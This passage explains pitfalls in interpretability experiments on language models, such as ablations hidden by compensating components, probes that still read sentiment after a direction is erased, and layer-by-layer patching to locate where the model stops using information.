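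Interventions can hide a component's role or suggest one that it doesn't normally have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which removing a component changed nothing because other parts of the model compensated, and cases in which copying part of a vector activated routes that the model doesn't normally use. Erasing a sentiment direction can mislead in a similar way. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states that ablating (erasing) a single direction "is not a necessity test". If a newly trained probe can still read sentiment after the erasure, the model may be able to as well.

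An answer shows what a system does with a particular prompt, which is what most users care about, but not how the system reached it. A wrong answer may also come from the prompt's wording. Using several prompts and asking for a score instead of a label can reduce this problem.

All three measurements should use the same sentences. Then, if a probe scores "not bad" as more positive than "bad" but the model gives the same answer for both, the mismatch can't come from the choice of sentences. The researcher can then patch the layers after the probed layer, one at a time, to find where the model stops using the information.
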